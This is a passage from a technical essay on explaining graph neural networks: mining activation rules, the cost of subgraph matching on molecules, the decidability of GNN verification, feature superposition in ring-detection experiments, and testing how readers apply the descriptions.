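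This matters for one of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' proposals, to include in a rule how often it occurs in a graph. They count activating nodes, so it is safe to prune with a minimum count but not with a maximum, because adding a component to the rule can bring a graph's count from above the maximum to below it.

### Matching is hard in general and easy in molecules

The search also has to check which ego-graphs contain each candidate. This is subgraph matching, which is NP-complete. Even the special case of deciding whether a graph has a cycle through all its nodes is NP-complete. Counting the copies of a candidate is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.

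These results concern patterns and graphs of any size. In a molecule where every atom has at most four neighbours, an ego-graph of radius 3 has at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 atoms. Trying every way to place a six-atom pattern with a marked centre means checking up to 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48 assignments, about 312 million.

Following the bonds is much faster. Once the centre is fixed, the next atom has at most four places, and each of the other four atoms has at most three, since one neighbour of the atom it attaches to is already in use. For each centre, there are therefore at most 4 × 3⁴ = 324 placements. Mutagen has about 131,500 atoms, so testing one pattern on the whole dataset means checking at most 43 million placements. The same procedure also counts the copies of the pattern, because it goes through all of them.

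The number of placements stays small mainly because each node has few neighbours, and less because the radius is small. In a social network where people have 1,000 neighbours, the same six-node pattern has up to $10^{15}$ placements around a single node.

### Checking a description on all graphs

Running the network on a few new graphs can refute a description but can't prove it. A proof would have to show that, in every possible graph, the component is active at every node where the description is true.

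For the truncated-ReLU networks of Benedikt and colleagues, we can put this question to a single network. If $x$ and $y$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and $T$ is truncated ReLU, then

$$\text{NOT } x = T(1-x), \qquad x \text{ AND } y = T(x+y-1), \qquad \text{count} \geq \delta \;=\; T(\text{count}-\delta+1)$$

Stacking such layers lets a network compute any formula of the counting logic. We combine the description and the component into one network that outputs 1 exactly at the nodes where the description is true but the component is inactive. The description holds on all graphs if this network never outputs 1. Deciding whether a network outputs 1 for at least one node of some graph is called the satisfiability problem.

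Whether an algorithm can decide if some graph gives a required output depends on details of the network's architecture. In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm can always decide this for ReLU networks that sum messages and give one output for the whole graph, if graphs may have any size and the labels are expressive enough. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings that no algorithm solves in general. For outputs at single nodes, they proved that verification is possible if the number of neighbours is limited.

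Sums over the whole graph are a common source of trouble. Benedikt and colleagues show this with Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions and which no algorithm can solve. To express 2 × 3 = 6 as a graph, take two nodes of type B, three of type C and six of type A. Require that

- each B node has edges to as many A nodes as there are C nodes in the whole graph, and
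- each A node has an edge from exactly one B node.

Any graph that meets these conditions has B × C nodes of type A. A layer that can compare a node's number of neighbours with a count over the whole graph can therefore check multiplication. An algorithm for satisfiability would then solve Hilbert's problem.

Most graph classifiers, though, sum over the whole graph only at the end. Benedikt, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* that satisfiability is decidable for networks with truncated ReLU activations if no layer sums over both a node's neighbours and the whole graph.

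Another solution is to treat numbers as computers store them, with a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) proved in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* that verification is possible for such networks. It is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no fast algorithm is known for it. Adding sums over the whole graph makes verification harder still, as the title of *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) indicates.

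| Activation or arithmetic | Sums over | Restriction | Decidable? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated ReLU | Neighbours | None | Yes, PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Truncated ReLU | Neighbours and whole graph | None | No | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| Truncated ReLU | Neighbours and whole graph | Never both in one layer | Yes | Benedikt and colleagues, 2026 |
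| ReLU | Neighbours | Messages only travel one way along directed edges | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| ReLU | Neighbours | None | No | Benedikt and colleagues, 2024 |
| ReLU | Neighbours | Limited number of neighbours | Yes | Sälzer and Lange |
| Fixed-width numbers | Neighbours | None | Yes, PSPACE-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |

NEXPTIME-complete problems are believed to be harder than PSPACE-complete ones, and are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that with ordinary ReLU, the problem is undecidable for undirected graphs too, and molecular graphs are undirected.

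None of these results exactly covers the GCNs in the INSIDE-GNN experiments, because those GCNs normalise by degree. For molecules, the question is still decidable in principle. With at most four neighbours per atom, there are finitely many unfolding trees of any given depth, so we could run the GCN on all of them. But with ten elements there are about 10,000 trees of depth 1, $3 \times 10^{13}$ of depth 2 and $10^{42}$ of depth 3. Chemical rules would exclude many of these, but hardly enough to make running the GCN on the rest practical.

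The counting logic also can't express rings. To check a description such as "in a triangle", we would have to go through ego-graphs instead of trees.

A decision procedure can also help with ambiguity. Benedikt and colleagues note that their results on satisfiability also apply to whether two networks agree on all graphs, so an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions in the local counting logic are equivalent. If they aren't, they give different results on some tree whose depth is at most the number of layers needed to compute them. Running the network on that tree can rule out one of the descriptions.

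### Features spread over several components

So far we have assumed that we want to describe a component or a set of active components, but a feature may not correspond to either. Suppose two components both have the value 1 at most nodes. Feature P raises both by 1, and feature Q raises component 1 by 1 and lowers component 2 by 1.

| Features present | Component 1 | Component 2 | Active components |
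|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | Both |
| P | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Q | 2 | 0 | Only component 1 |
| P and Q | 3 | 1 | Both |

The next layer can recover both features exactly, P from the sum of the components and Q from their difference. But component 1 responds to both features, so any description of it alone has to mix them. In INSIDE-GNN's activation matrix, nodes with only P, nodes with both features and nodes with neither all look the same. A rule can single out the remaining nodes, those with only Q, but it must be able to require component 2 to be inactive. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose adding inactive components for a similar reason, and Kamal and colleagues have tried it with mixed results.

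*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component polysemantic if it responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Superposition is a more specific term, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines by overlapping feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features. In the example, the directions of P and Q are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. A different choice of axes would give each feature its own component.

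In the ring experiments of Pertl and colleagues, the directions themselves often overlapped. They found the direction for each ring size by fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to the hidden vectors. The networks received only the degree of each node as input and had to distinguish a class that required a triangle and a hexagon from one that required a square and a pentagon. The table shows the share of networks, out of 250 training runs per architecture, in which at least two ring sizes had almost the same direction (an absolute cosine above 0.9). GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

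| Network | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Whole graph, mean pooling | Whole graph, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88% | 79% | 45% | 20% |
| GAT | 64% | 63% | 10% | 12% |
| GIN | 44% | 41% | 1% | 9% |

The directions overlap most in the GCN, the type of network that INSIDE-GNN explains. The overlapping pairs were usually triangles and squares, or pentagons and hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing, since detectors for similar ring sizes have to reuse the same short closed walks. In 15 per cent of the GCNs with mean pooling, all four directions nearly coincided, effectively forming a single feature for being in a ring.

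Some of this may not be superposition. A probe counted as successful if its AUC was at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, so some networks may barely distinguish pentagons from hexagons at single nodes. Those networks would have one vague feature rather than two that share a direction.

More components don't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, Pertl and colleagues used chains of 20 nodes with 16 possible labels, and the network had to report which labels occurred on two adjacent nodes. As they widened the last layer, the overlap fell, rose at around 16 components, and then fell again. In wide networks, the directions for whole graphs were close to the best possible arrangement. But ego-graph patterns describe single nodes, and the directions for single nodes often stayed about as crowded as random ones, or worse.

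Some networks also stayed accurate while using fewer dimensions than they had features to represent. One cause is that ReLU can set a component to zero on the whole dataset. Replacing it with leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, greatly reduced the number of these dead components. Giving more weight to the largest values when combining neighbours made features line up better with single components. Both changes have to be made before training, so they don't help with an existing network.

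For an existing network, we could describe directions instead of components, and take as positive examples the nodes that score highest along a direction. Probes only find directions for concepts that someone has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions, only a few of which are active at once, don't need the concepts to be specified in advance. But a direction found this way may have no short description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words.

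INSIDE-GNN mines each layer separately, so the same feature can appear in layers 1, 2 and 3 as three different rules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest treating the earlier layers as prior knowledge when mining a later one. A rule in layer 2 would then score well only if layer 1 didn't already make it likely.

Descriptions of earlier features could also serve as vocabulary for describing later ones. If a first-layer rule means "next to a halogen", a second-layer rule might be "has two neighbours that are next to a halogen", which is much shorter than listing every combination of elements. The logical distillation by Pluska and colleagues builds its formulas this way. But an error in the first description carries over to every later one that uses it. *MINAR* (2026) also studies the inner mechanisms of GNNs, in networks trained to carry out algorithms. The steps of these algorithms are known,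 which should make it easier to tell whether a description is right.

### What a reader can apply

A description is useful only if a person can use it to work out where the feature is present. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues penalise long rules to spare the reader effort, but they didn't test the size of the penalty on readers. In GnnXemplar's user study, people found rules in plain English easier to interpret than earlier explanations. That is encouraging, but two readers can find a rule easy to interpret and still disagree about where the feature is present.

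People can easily make mistakes with NOT. "Not next to an oxygen" and "next to something other than an oxygen" sound similar, but in ethanol, ignoring hydrogens, the carbon bonded to the oxygen also has a carbon neighbour, so only the second phrase is true of it. Subgraph drawings can also mislead, because a reader who sees a chain of three carbons may not realise that the pattern also matches a ring.

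In a direct test, people would get a description and a set of unfamiliar molecules, and mark the atoms where they think the component is active. Researchers could compare their answers with the network's activations. Different groups could get the same description as a drawing, a formula or a sentence. The molecules should include some for which likely misreadings lead to wrong answers, since otherwise a reader could misunderstand the description and still mark every atom correctly.
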